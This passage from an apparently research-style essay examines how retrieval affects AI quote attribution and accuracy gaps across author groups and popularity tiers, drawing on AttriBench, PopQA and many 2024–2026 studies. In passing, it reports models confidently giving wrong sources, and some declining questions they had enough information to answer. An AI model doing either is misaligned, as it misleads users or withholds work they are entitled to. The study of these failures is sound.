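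The over-represented authors tend to be those near the centre of the embedding space, which Alipoormolabashi and colleagues calculated as the average of all the authors' embeddings. An invented example in two dimensions shows why. Three authors' embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, and the search returns the two closest authors. A text at 20° is closest to the author at 0° (a cosine of 0.94), then the author at 45° (0.91). A text at 70° is closest to the author at 90°, then the author at 45°. The search therefore returns the middle author for both texts, even though that author is not the best match for either.

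Being near the centre didn't help authors get credit for their own work, and the ones the systems easily found from their own texts tended to be further out. A central author can therefore appear often for other people's writing and still be hard to find from their own.

AttriBench's search compares single quotes rather than whole authors, but the same geometry applies. The quotes nearest the centre are probably general remarks about love, time or courage, which resemble many other quotes. An author known for such remarks would appear often among the retrieved pairs, as would any author with many quotes in the collection.

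It is unknown whether this favours any demographic group. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues used no demographic data, although the blog posts in one of their datasets came with the writers' age and gender. Researchers could test this for quotes without running a language model, by listing the neighbours of every AttriBench quote and counting how many come from authors in each group. A search that favoured no group would draw about a quarter of the neighbours from each.

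The count should also include how often a neighbour belongs to the same group as the real author. The neighbours of a quote about segregation are probably other quotes about segregation, many of them by Black authors. A wrongly credited author would then often belong to the same group as the real one, as when Maya Angelou gets credit for Hurston's sentence.

### What models do with irrelevant passages

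A list of wrong names does no harm if the model ignores it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how hard a passage is to ignore. They gave a model a question and one passage that didn't answer it, with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer wasn't there. For a question q and a passage p,

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

When a passage scores 0.9, the model has only a 10% chance of declining to answer. Amiraz and colleagues calculated the scores for seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that mostly the same passages distracted all of them.

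Better search made irrelevant passages more distracting. Those near the top of the search results distracted models more than those further down, and re-ranking the results with a second program increased the effect of the top ones further. A passage has to look like an answer to rank high, and that resemblance also makes a model more likely to use it.

Distracting passages also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained the right passage. A passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by between 5.9 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 11.5 points (Qwen 2.5 3B), and one with a score below 0.2 lowered it by between 0.5 and 5.4 points. The four neighbours in AttriBench did not lower accuracy by a comparable amount under the direct prompt, presumably because an exact copy of the quote with a score of 1.0 is easy to identify.

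The damage can be much greater when the right passage is missing. On trivia questions with no relevant passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.8% correctly. Amiraz and colleagues trained it on 800 questions from a different dataset, accompanied by highly distracting passages, and its accuracy rose to 68.9%. Training with ordinary search results raised accuracy to only 56.8%. The 800 questions can't have supplied the trivia answers, so the model's weights must already have encoded many answers that it didn't give.

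One of their examples suggests that most quote neighbours are mild distractors. The question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films had a distracting effect of at most 0.34 across the seven models. A passage that mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a common wrong answer had an effect as high as 1.0. Falcon 3 3B answered with that film when it was given this passage after the right one.

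A pair with a clearly different quote is like the passage about other songs, because it contains the right kind of answer but for something else. A pair with a slightly different wording of the same quote, such as the newspaper's version of Hurston's line under Angelou's name, is more like the passage about the common mistake. The two kinds of pair could have very different effects, so an experiment should report them separately.

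*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from two datasets. In one condition, Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer and kept the five highest-ranked passages that didn't. The models were instructed to use only the passages, and their answer format let them decline. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, they answered fewer than 4% of the questions. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7%, but this fell to 1% when Setiawan instructed it to decline if the passages were insufficient.

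In another condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one and placed the passage among four that didn't contain the answer. With the same instruction to decline, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or fact. Reasoning step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%, since a false passage can still contain enough information to answer the question.

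When given irrelevant passages, the models also declined questions they could otherwise have answered. Without any passages, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 32.7% of the eligible questions from one dataset. With five irrelevant passages and the instruction to use only those, it attempted 3% of the same questions. A model that did the same with quotes would lose the most correct names in the group where it had recalled the most. White men's lead would disappear on the quotes that the search missed, because the model would name hardly any authors from any group.

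### When the context is insufficient

AttriBench's prompt includes no instruction to rely on the retrieved pairs and no option to decline. The tests by Joren and colleagues are closer to AttriBench in one respect, because their models could and often did answer from memory. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is correct. By this definition, a pair that credits the quote to the wrong person is sufficient, and five pairs with other quotes are not.

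To sort their questions, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then classed each answer as correct, wrong or declined:

| Context | Correct answers | Wrong answers and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | More common, especially in the larger models | Usually more wrong answers than refusals |
| Insufficient | Less common, but still 35–62% in the leading models | More of both, and many wrong answers in every model |

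Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o when the context was insufficient, but gave fewer correct answers. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in that comparison, gave the most wrong answers on two of the three datasets.

Adding retrieved text changed some models' abstention rates far more than others'. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without it and only 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures include questions that the retrieved text had enough information to answer, so many of Gemini's new answers were right. But a model that names no author for an unfamiliar quote may start naming one when the prompt contains a list of retrieved pairs.

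Two studies found the same tendency to choose from what the prompt offers. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions but left an option for "insufficient information". GPT-4o did best, choosing that option only 38.2% of the time. The task resembles choosing from a list of candidate authors that omits the right one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o looked up values less accurately as the number of near-miss entries grew. A manual check confirmed that its wrong answers were values from those entries, though there were only ten trials per condition.

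Some newer models make the opposite mistake and decline to answer when they have enough information. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured this rate at 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12.0% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Many of the models also gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient, so the same model can make both mistakes.

Hard distractors also do more harm in longer prompts. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the mix of hard and easy distractors given to Qwen2.5-7B. In prompts of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), accuracy fell from 89.0% with no hard distractors to 84.0% when 80% of the distractors were hard. In prompts of about 128,000 tokens, it fell from 87.0% to 62.5%, and the first 10% of hard distractors caused more than half of the drop. Five short quotes take up a few hundred tokens at most, so their harm is more likely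 to come from their content than from their number.

### When a neighbour has the right author

Neighbours can help, most obviously when one is another quote by the same person. Berman and colleagues included up to ten quotes per author, so removing a quote's own pair often leaves others under the right name. The matched authors have equal numbers of quotes, so retrieval has the same number of chances to return a second quote by the right author for every group. An ordinary collection wouldn't guarantee this. If it holds more quotes by each White man than by each Black woman, retrieval is more likely to return another quote by the right author when the missing quote is by a White man.

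How often the search would find these quotes depends on what the embeddings capture. In the study by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, SBERT put the right author in the top eight for 15% of queries on Reddit, 28% on fan fiction and 61% on blogs. The figures for LUAR, which was trained to recognise authors, were 82%, 53% and 97%. SBERT is the better guide to AttriBench, whose embedding model also compares meaning. But the SBERT results came from whole documents, and a quote of 5 to 30 words contains much less information about its author. The search should be easier in AttriBench in one respect, because each set has only about 3,000 authors, compared with 9,000 for the blogs and far more for Reddit.

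This gives a way to split m, the accuracy when the true pair is absent. Let a be the share of missed quotes for which some neighbour has the right author. The model is right at rate m₁ for those quotes and m₀ for the rest, so

m = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

As an invented example, suppose that m₁ is 0.5 and m₀ is 0.15 for every group, but a is 0.3 for group A and 0.1 for group B. Then m is 0.255 for A and 0.185 for B. The model treats both groups alike, but m is seven points higher for A because the collection holds more other work by A's authors. No published study appears to have measured a or m₁ for quotes.

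The real author's name appearing among the neighbours also doesn't prove authorship. A model that learns to pick whichever author appears twice in the list will be right when those two quotes are by the real author, but wrong when they are by someone else who often writes on the same subject.

Context can help even when it doesn't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues found that a model given insufficient context could correctly answer some questions it got wrong with no context. The retrieved text sometimes supplied one missing link in a chain of facts, and sometimes clarified an ambiguous question. Neighbours by several writers of the Harlem Renaissance, the Black literary movement of the 1920s and 1930s, might similarly point a model towards Hurston, but they might equally lead it to name one of those writers instead.

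### How often live search misses

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025) reports that AI tools with web search usually failed to identify the source of news excerpts. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

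More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, used hedging language in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

The test shows how these tools behaved when the search failed, but it doesn't measure how often the search succeeded. The researchers couldn't see what each tool had retrieved, and some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers. They ran each excerpt through each tool once and graded the article, publisher and link rather than the writer's name. A quotation that appears on hundreds of websites should be easier to find than a sentence from one news story, although many of those sites may credit the wrong person.

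The Tow Center doesn't appear to have repeated the excerpt test. CJR's list of later articles by one of its two authors, which runs to the end of October 2026, doesn't include a repeat. The closest thing to an update is a larger test with different questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots' average accuracy was 88.1%, and four of them exceeded 90%.

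Live search has clearly improved, but the two results aren't directly comparable. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer along with four wrong ones, and the chatbots could take the facts from any source. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 points. Asking for the author of a quote is this harder, open-ended kind of question.

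Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it answered from a source on the same topic that gave different details. It misread the right source in only 3.3%. Suzgun and colleagues call the answers from these same-topic sources "smart wrong" because they agree with the text that the chatbot found. One variety, "quote-attribution displacement", occurs when a chatbot can't find the article with a speaker's claim and reconstructs an answer from general knowledge of the subject.

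These errors also varied by language. Accuracy was 79.3% on questions in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. With search switched off, the chatbots got about 57% of the English questions right and close to 60% of the Hindi ones. Search raised accuracy in both languages but left Hindi about ten points behind English. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often reported different figures.

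This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example with unequal hit rates, where both groups gain and the gap grows. The groups here are languages rather than authors. Part of the difference arose because the BBC's Hindi service published more local stories, which were harder in every language, and because all the searches came from servers in the United States. Still, the result shows that a search system can work less well for one group even when the models start out about equally accurate on both.

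A chatbot can also fail to search, which has the same result for the user as a search that misses the source. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* in which some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. A chatbot that finds a source may still not credit it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news events and found that answers linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsroom in the text.

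### AttriBench without the true pair

AttriBench needs one more condition to show how neighbours affect attribution for each group. The program would retrieve pairs as before, delete the true pair and leave the four neighbours and their scores in the prompt. Researchers would then compare the answers with those from no-context prompting on the same quotes. Setiawan's experiment has almost this design, but it uses factual questions and has no groups of authors.

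Deleting each quote's pair is better than relying on the quotes whose pairs a search happens to miss, since those quotes may be unusually obscure. Keeping four pairs rather than adding a fifth also means that only one thing differs from the original experiment.

Any pair that words the same quote differently should go into a separate run, since it may act more like a false pair than a neighbour. Another run could leave out the similarity scores, because no score reaches 1.0 once the true pair is removed, and that might lead a model to treat none of the examples as a match.

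The results should give the shares of right names, wrong names and answers with no name for each group, because accuracy alone could mislead. The first row of this table repeats GPT-5.1's results for the indirect prompt without pairs, in percent. The other rows are invented outcomes, which assume that no neighbour has the right author:

| What GPT-5.1 does with the neighbours | White men: right, wrong, none | Black women: right, wrong, none | Gap in right names, in points |
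|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 18.3, 34.6, 47.1 | 11.4, 24.7, 63.9 | 6.9 |
| Adds a neighbour's author to half the answers that named nobody | 18.3, 58.1, 23.6 | 11.4, 56.6, 32.0 | 6.9 |
| Replaces half the names it gave with a neighbour's author | 9.2, 43.7, 47.1 | 5.7, 30.4, 63.9 | 3.5 |
| Names nobody unless the quote is in the list | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the gap in right names stays the same, but wrong names rise by 32 points for Black women and by 23.5 for White men. The model had left more of Black women's quotes without an author, so more of them could be given a wrong name. In the last two rows, the gap narrows only because White men started with more right names and lost more of them, so reporting the gap alone would make the worst outcome for authors look like the fairest.

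Wrong names should be split further by whether they come from the list. If most do, the neighbours are causing the errors, and a better search or a shorter list might prevent them. If the model gives the same wrong names with and without neighbours, the errors come from its training.

The test would be precise enough to be useful with the 1,991 quotes per group in the Intersectional set. If the neighbours changed the outcome for one quote in ten, the standard error would be about 0.7 points for the change in each group and about 1 point for the difference between two groups. With only 300 quotes per group, as in the runs with pairs for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, too large to detect a small effect.

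The practical importance of the result would depend on the hit rate. A ten-point drop in m lowers a group's overall accuracy by one point at a hit rate of 90%, and by five points at 50%. The neighbours may hardly matter for a system that searches a good collection of famous quotes, but they would matter most for authors whom the collection covers poorly.

Researchers could use the same answers to see who receives the misplaced credit, by comparing the group of each wrongly named person with the group of the real author. They could also calculate the misattribution index for both the retrieved neighbours and the names in the answers. A higher index for the answers would mean that the model concentrates credit on a few authors more than the search does, perhaps by choosing the most famous name in the list.

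## Whether little-known subjects gain most from retrieval

Models recall little-known authors least often, so a retrieved name should help most with those authors. If one group's authors are less well known than another's, retrieval would narrow the gap between the groups. Two experiments on Wikipedia subjects had different results. In PopQA (2022), retrieval helped most with little-known subjects, but Dehghan and McDonald found that it mostly widened the differences between groups, including groups based on popularity. Much of the disagreement comes from how well the search worked for each group and how the researchers scored the answers.

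### PopQA and the answers that retrieval spoiled

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to almost unknown. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata and used templates to turn them into questions, such as who directed a certain film or which city someone was born in. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered the questions from memory, and then again with the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search in the prompt.

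Without retrieval, large and small models did almost equally badly on little-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly and davinci-003, a much larger version of GPT-3, answered 19%. The larger models' advantage came mostly from popular subjects, so the gap between popular and little-known subjects grew with model size. But when given retrieved paragraphs, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters outperformed unaided davinci-003 on the same 4,000 questions.

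For the most popular subjects, davinci-003 did as well or better without retrieval. To find out why, the researchers sorted all its answers by whether they were right with and without a paragraph from Contriever, an embedding model. The hit rate in this table is the share of questions for which the paragraph contained the answer:

| Answers from davinci-003 | Share of questions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
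| Right both with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong both with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval turned wrong answers into right ones on 17% of the questions and right answers into wrong ones on 10%, for a net gain of seven points. Accuracy rose from about 51% without retrieval to 84% with it when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, but fell from about 22% to 10% when it didn't.

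The missed questions were therefore harder to begin with, and the irrelevant paragraph then halved the model's accuracy on them. A failed search can only cause errors on questions the model could already answer, so it can reduce accuracy more for well-known subjects.

### The same questions with two kinds of search

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, repeated PopQA with four models and divided the questions into three tiers by how often the subject occurs. They compared several search methods, including Contriever and BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The table gives accuracy in percent for the least and most frequent tiers, with the gap between them in points:

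| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3, 18.2 (gap 6.9) | 24.9, 24.5 (gap −0.4) | 19.2, 39.1 (gap 19.9) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 13.5, 28.9 (gap 15.4) | 29.1, 29.2 (gap 0.1) | 25.6, 40.7 (gap 15.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.9, 29.9 (gap 18.0) | 24.7, 30.1 (gap 5.4) | 23.7, 39.1 (gap 15.4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7, 50.3 (gap 27.6) | 30.5, 42.6 (gap 12.1) | 29.7, 52.7 (gap 23.0) |

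BM25 narrowed the gap in every model. Contriever nearly tripled the gap in GPT-J, left it about the same in GPT-NeoX and narrowed it modestly in the other two models. The questions and models were the same for both retrieval methods, so whether little-known subjects gained most depended on the retrieval method.

The hit rates largely explain this. They count a question as a hit if the answer appears anywhere in the top ten passages:

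| Search method | Hit rate, least frequent tier | Hit rate, most frequent tier |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| BGE | 53.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |

The last four are embedding models, and BGE, Gemma and NV-Embed are stronger than Contriever. All three improved on it more for the most frequent tier than for the least frequent one. NV-Embed's hit rate is 9.9 points higher than Contriever's for the most frequent tier, but only 2.7 points higher for the least frequent. Replacing Contriever with NV-Embed would therefore improve results on average but widen the gap in hit rates.

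Embedding models have trouble with rare names. For example, for a question about where John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, was born, Contriever's top passage is about John X of Antioch, a church leader born in 1955. The two names are nearly the same, and both were rare in the model's training data. BM25 matches words directly, so it gives heavy weight to the rare part of a name.

BM25 narrowed the gap partly by lowering accuracy on well-known subjects, where GPT-3.5 fell from 50.3% to 42.6% when given BM25's passages. *When Not to Trust Language Models* proposes retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold and letting the model answer the rest from memory. The best version of this method raised accuracy on PopQA to 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. But it would also preserve more of the gap. If GPT-3.5 used BM25 for the least frequent tier and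 its memory for the most frequent, it would score 30.5% and 50.3%, a gap of 19.8 points, compared with 12.1 if it always used BM25. The gap would be wider only because accuracy on the most frequent tier would be higher. Accuracy on the least frequent tier would be the same.

Zhang and colleagues also used a second set of questions, EntityQuestions, on which the two models with the poorest recall of well-known subjects had only small gaps without retrieval. GPT-J's gap was 3.2 points, and it grew to 6.6 with BM25 and 13.7 with Contriever. GPT-3.5 started with a gap of 16.2 points, which shrank to 5.9 with Contriever and disappeared with BM25. The gap also grew in models with poor recall in AttriBench, but there it grew because they left out some groups' names more often than others'.

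### Later models and other collections

Some newer models still recall facts about well-known subjects better than facts about little-known ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 subjects into three tiers by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, and measured recall, the share of the facts about a subject that a model could produce. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24.2% in the lowest tier to 38.7% in the highest, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 26.4% to 36.2%. Llama 4 Scout's recall was below 9% in every tier, so there was almost no gap for retrieval to narrow.

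A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, using facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. In ten of the models, the gap between popular and rare facts was substantially larger for recall of stored facts than for storage. Some of the benefit of retrieval for little-known subjects may therefore come from helping the model recall facts it has already stored, which a passage could do without containing the answer.

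The closest recent test to quote attribution is *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025), which has a database of about four million people and multiple-choice questions about them at six levels of difficulty. It divides the people into three tiers by Wikipedia page views. On the simplest questions, which ask for facts such as a birth date, models without retrieval were 6 to 27 points more accurate for the best-known people than for the least-known. With retrieval, this lead nearly disappeared in the stronger models and reversed in some of the weaker ones. One weaker model's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 96.9% for the least-known people and from 45.7% to 85.7% for the best-known.

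Cekinmez and colleagues generated the questions from the same database that the program searched, so the database always contained an answer. AttriBench has this advantage too, which is probably why both experiments show such large gains for the people whom models recall least.

A collection that leaves out little-known subjects gives the opposite result. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) collected 500 questions on little-known PopQA subjects and searched 500,000 passages, a small fraction of Wikipedia, for the answers. Every search method had a hit rate of 0%. A better embedding model can't find an answer that isn't in the collection.

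A search can also miss a subject that is in the collection. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often embedding models ranked a subject's Wikipedia paragraph in the top 50 of 800 when the query was a related subject, such as a church and the style in which it was built. Contriever did so for about 11% of queries on average, compared with 6% for a random ranking. This task is harder than answering PopQA's questions because the relation is often indirect. More relevant here, simple programs could predict a subject's score from its embedding alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so the same subjects would be missed repeatedly.

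Retrieval also makes some right answers wrong. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a small model that can look up facts as it writes. Forcing it to do so for each of 1,399 PopQA questions corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong. In a sample of 45 errors the model made when running normally, 32 occurred because the search returned no text containing the answer, and only one because the model misused the right text.

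### Dehghan and McDonald's two standards

Dehghan and McDonald compared groups of Wikipedia articles on cities, geography and military history. They grouped the articles in four ways, by popularity, age of the topic, age of the article and initial letter. None of these groupings is demographic. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did two tasks, writing an article and writing the title for an article, with and without ten retrieved documents. The search methods were BM25, Contriever and SPLADE, which matches words but learns how much weight to give them.

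The title task resembles quote attribution with retrieved pairs mostly in form. Its prompt contains similar articles with their titles, just as AttriBench's contains similar quotes with their authors, and the model has to supply the missing title for one more article. But an article about a town usually contains the town's name, whereas a quote almost never contains its author's. The retrieved titles may therefore help most by showing how Wikipedia words a title, while AttriBench's retrieved pairs supply the answer itself.

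Dehghan and McDonald scored both tasks with ROUGE-L, which compares a model's text with the original. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, then

precision P = L ÷ number of words in the model's text

recall R = L ÷ number of words in the original

ROUGE-L = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage. Suppose the original title is "Lake Bled". If a model writes "Lake Bohinj", a different lake, it matches one word, so P and R are both 1/2 and the score is 50. If it writes "A Lake in Slovenia Called Bled", it matches both words, so R is 1 and P is 2/6, but the score is still 50 even though this describes the right lake. Titles in the test average only two or three words, so a single word changes the score a lot.

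For a group g, let AC(g) be the average score of its articles. The two standards of fairness use the range across groups, which is the highest value minus the lowest:

equal accuracy: the range of AC(g) with retrieval is 0

equal improvement: the range of [AC(g) with retrieval − AC(g) without retrieval] is 0

None of the systems met either standard. That isn't surprising, because a range is zero only if every group has exactly the same average, which would hardly ever happen even if a system treated all groups identically. It is more useful to compare the range with and without retrieval.

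### Wider gaps in articles and narrower ones in titles

Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval mostly amplifies the differences in accuracy. Their results for the title task are more favourable than that. These are the ranges across popularity groups for geography, in ROUGE-L points:

| Task and model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever and SPLADE, lower value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 14.8, 14.9 |
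| Articles, Gemma-2-9B | 8.3 | 20.8 | 16.8, 17.8 |
| Titles, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0, 3.0 |
| Titles, Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 | 13.9 | 9.6, 9.9 |

Retrieval at least doubled the popularity range when the models wrote articles and cut it by more than 40% when they wrote titles. The contrast extends beyond popularity. For geography titles, Gemma's range shrank in ten of the twelve combinations of grouping and search method, and Llama's in eight. One of the biggest proportional drops was for military history titles, where BM25 cut Gemma's range across ages of topic from 10.8 to 1.6. But for titles of articles on cities, one search method raised Gemma's range across ages of topic from 13.3 to 26.1.

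The range between groups can shrink because a group that was behind overtakes another. Among all the tests, the improvements were least equal for Gemma's geography titles with BM25, where one popularity group gained 36.7 points more than another. Retrieval reduced the range across groups from 24.8 points to 13.9. The group that gained most must therefore have started at least 36.7 − 13.9 = 22.8 points behind the other and finished at least 36.7 − 24.8 = 11.9 points ahead.

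The published ranges don't show which group was ahead, so the growing range for articles doesn't show that popular places benefited most. Many Wikipedia articles about villages follow a formula that gives the district, the country and the population. A model with ten such articles in its prompt could copy the formula, and the shared phrases would raise its ROUGE-L score even if the facts were wrong. If so, little-known places could have gained more than famous ones, whose articles vary more, even though the range grew. Publishing the score of each popularity group would show which gained most.

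### How much could be chance

The test used 159 articles on cities, 144 on geography and 245 on military history. Four equal groups would have 36 geography articles each. If individual article scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for such short texts, each group's average has a standard error of 5 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the four averages is then about 10 points for geography, and about 8 for military history, even if the model performs equally well on every group. The drop from 10.8 to 1.6 could be mostly chance, especially since it stands out from many similar comparisons.

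The grouping by initial letter provides a rough check on the popularity gap, because a model has little reason to write better titles for places that start with one letter than another. Without retrieval, Gemma's range for geography titles was at least 20.7 points across initial letters, compared with 24.8 across popularity groups. Some of the letter effect might be real, for example if many titles start with "Lake" or "List", but the popularity gap is only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence about the effect of popularity.

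For articles, the popularity range grows from 8.3 to between 16.8 and 20.8. Chance is a less likely explanation here than it is for titles, because articles are longer and their scores probably vary less. The range grows in both models and with all three search methods, but these six results aren't independent, because they all come from the same 144 articles.

Having only four groups also limits what Dehghan and McDonald could learn about causes. They calculated how much of the retrieved text came from each group, how useful it was and how much the model relied on it, then correlated these figures with the groups' accuracy. Some correlations were positive and others were negative. Each correlation rests on four points, and two rankings of four groups will match perfectly, in the same or reverse order, one time in twelve by chance.

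### Room for improvement and the hit rate

To explain the negative correlations, Dehghan and McDonald suggest that a group with low accuracy has more room for improvement, and so can gain a lot even if little of the retrieved text is about it. The same idea helps to explain why the experiments disagree. Suppose that retrieval closes a share c of the distance between each group's accuracy and 100%. A group that starts at a% ends at

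a + c × (100 − a)

If c is the same for two groups, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − c) times its original size, because the group that starts lower has more room to improve and so gains more points. The gap can grow only if c is larger for the group that started ahead.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-J, c depends on the search method:

| Search method | c, least frequent tier | c, most frequent tier | Gap without retrieval | Gap with retrieval |
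|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| Contriever | 0.09 | 0.26 | 6.9 | 19.9 |

In both rows, the tier with the higher hit rate also has the higher c. GPT-J could answer few questions from memory in either tier, so nearly every hit was a chance to correct a wrong answer. The tier with more hits therefore gained more.

GPT-3.5 is different because it could already answer half of the questions about well-known subjects without retrieval. Contriever's hit rate was 27.7 points higher for these subjects, but many of the hits supplied answers that the model would have given anyway, and misses could turn right answers into wrong ones. GPT-3.5's c was 0.09 for the least frequent tier and 0.05 for the most frequent, and the gap between them narrowed from 27.6 to 23.0 points. The model's good recall of well-known subjects thus kept little-known ones from falling further behind.

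A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to gain from retrieval. *EAR* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek answered 83.0% correctly without retrieval, and none of the retrieval methods raised that figure. Mistral, which started lower, gained two or three points with one of the methods, though differences that small could be chance.

Room for improvement could also explain why retrieval narrowed the title gap in Dehghan and McDonald's geography results. Without retrieval, Gemma's popularity groups differed by 24.8 points in titles but only 8.3 in articles, so the title gap could shrink much more. But room for improvement can't explain why the article gap grew, since equal values of c would have narrowed it too. Either retrieval worked better for some groups of places, or equally useful retrieved material raised ROUGE-L scores more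 in some groups' articles than in others'. A group's article scores may also stop improving at 30 or 40 points, well short of 100, because two good articles about the same village can share few phrases.

### Little-known authors

PopQA questions name the little-known subject, and the search fails because it can't distinguish John XIX from John X. In quote attribution, the little-known name is the answer, so the search has only the quote to match. If the collection contains that quote word for word, an embedding model will give it the top score whoever wrote it, as in AttriBench. An author's obscurity would then reduce the hit rate mainly if the collection's compilers overlooked her quotes or recorded them in different wording.

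For that reason, the tests of embedding models on rare names probably overstate the disadvantage for little-known authors. The 0% hit rate with 500,000 passages is a more relevant warning. Little-known authors have the most to gain from retrieval, but only if their quotes are in the collection. A model is unlikely to recall an author with little published text, and her quotes could be missing from the collection for the same reason.

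AttriBench matches its groups on fame, but groups in an ordinary collection wouldn't be matched. In the corpus behind AttriBench, for example, White men are more famous on average than Black women. If retrieval worked better for famous authors, it would widen the gap between these two groups in such a collection, even if race and gender had no direct effect on the search. *When Not to Trust Language Models* raised a related concern in 2022, that models probably have less reliable knowledge of minority groups, and left whether retrieval would reduce the resulting bias to later research.

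AttriBench's data would allow a direct test, since they include a fame score for every author. Researchers could divide each group's authors into three tiers by fame and compare the gains from retrieved pairs. Under the direct prompt, the least famous authors would almost certainly gain most, because they start with the lowest accuracy and accuracy with pairs is near 100%. The result under the indirect prompt is harder to predict, because a model might omit unfamiliar names more often than familiar ones even when the prompt includes them. Little-known authors would then gain less than they could.

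## Changing what is retrieved to narrow a gap

If a search works better for one group than another, developers can change what it returns. Researchers have tested this mainly on questions where the system must name one of two acceptable people, such as a man and a woman. Two corrections from 2026 made those choices more even with little downside. But both corrections rely on either name being acceptable, and a quote has only one right author.

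### Choosing between two people

In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) built questions from 48 topics on which Wikipedia editors collaborate. Each question offers a man and a woman as candidates. For example, a question might ask which answer is relevant to computer science and offer Alan Turing, Grace Hopper, "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide". Both people are relevant, so either name or "Both" counts as correct. A model that always chose Turing would be 100% accurate, so Wu and colleagues also compared how many correct answers named only the man or only the woman.

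Giving Llama 3 8B five retrieved Wikipedia documents raised its accuracy on these questions from 87.6% to 90.5%. The share of correct answers that named only the man rose from 22.2% to 24.2%, and the share that named only the woman rose from 20.7% to 22.0%, so the balance hardly changed.

A second version of the test is closer to quote attribution because only one of the two people is relevant. Wu and colleagues ran it with men and women, and again with Europeans and non-Europeans:

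| The only right answer | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| The man | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| The non-European | 48.7% | 38.2% |
| The European | 36.6% | 46.1% |

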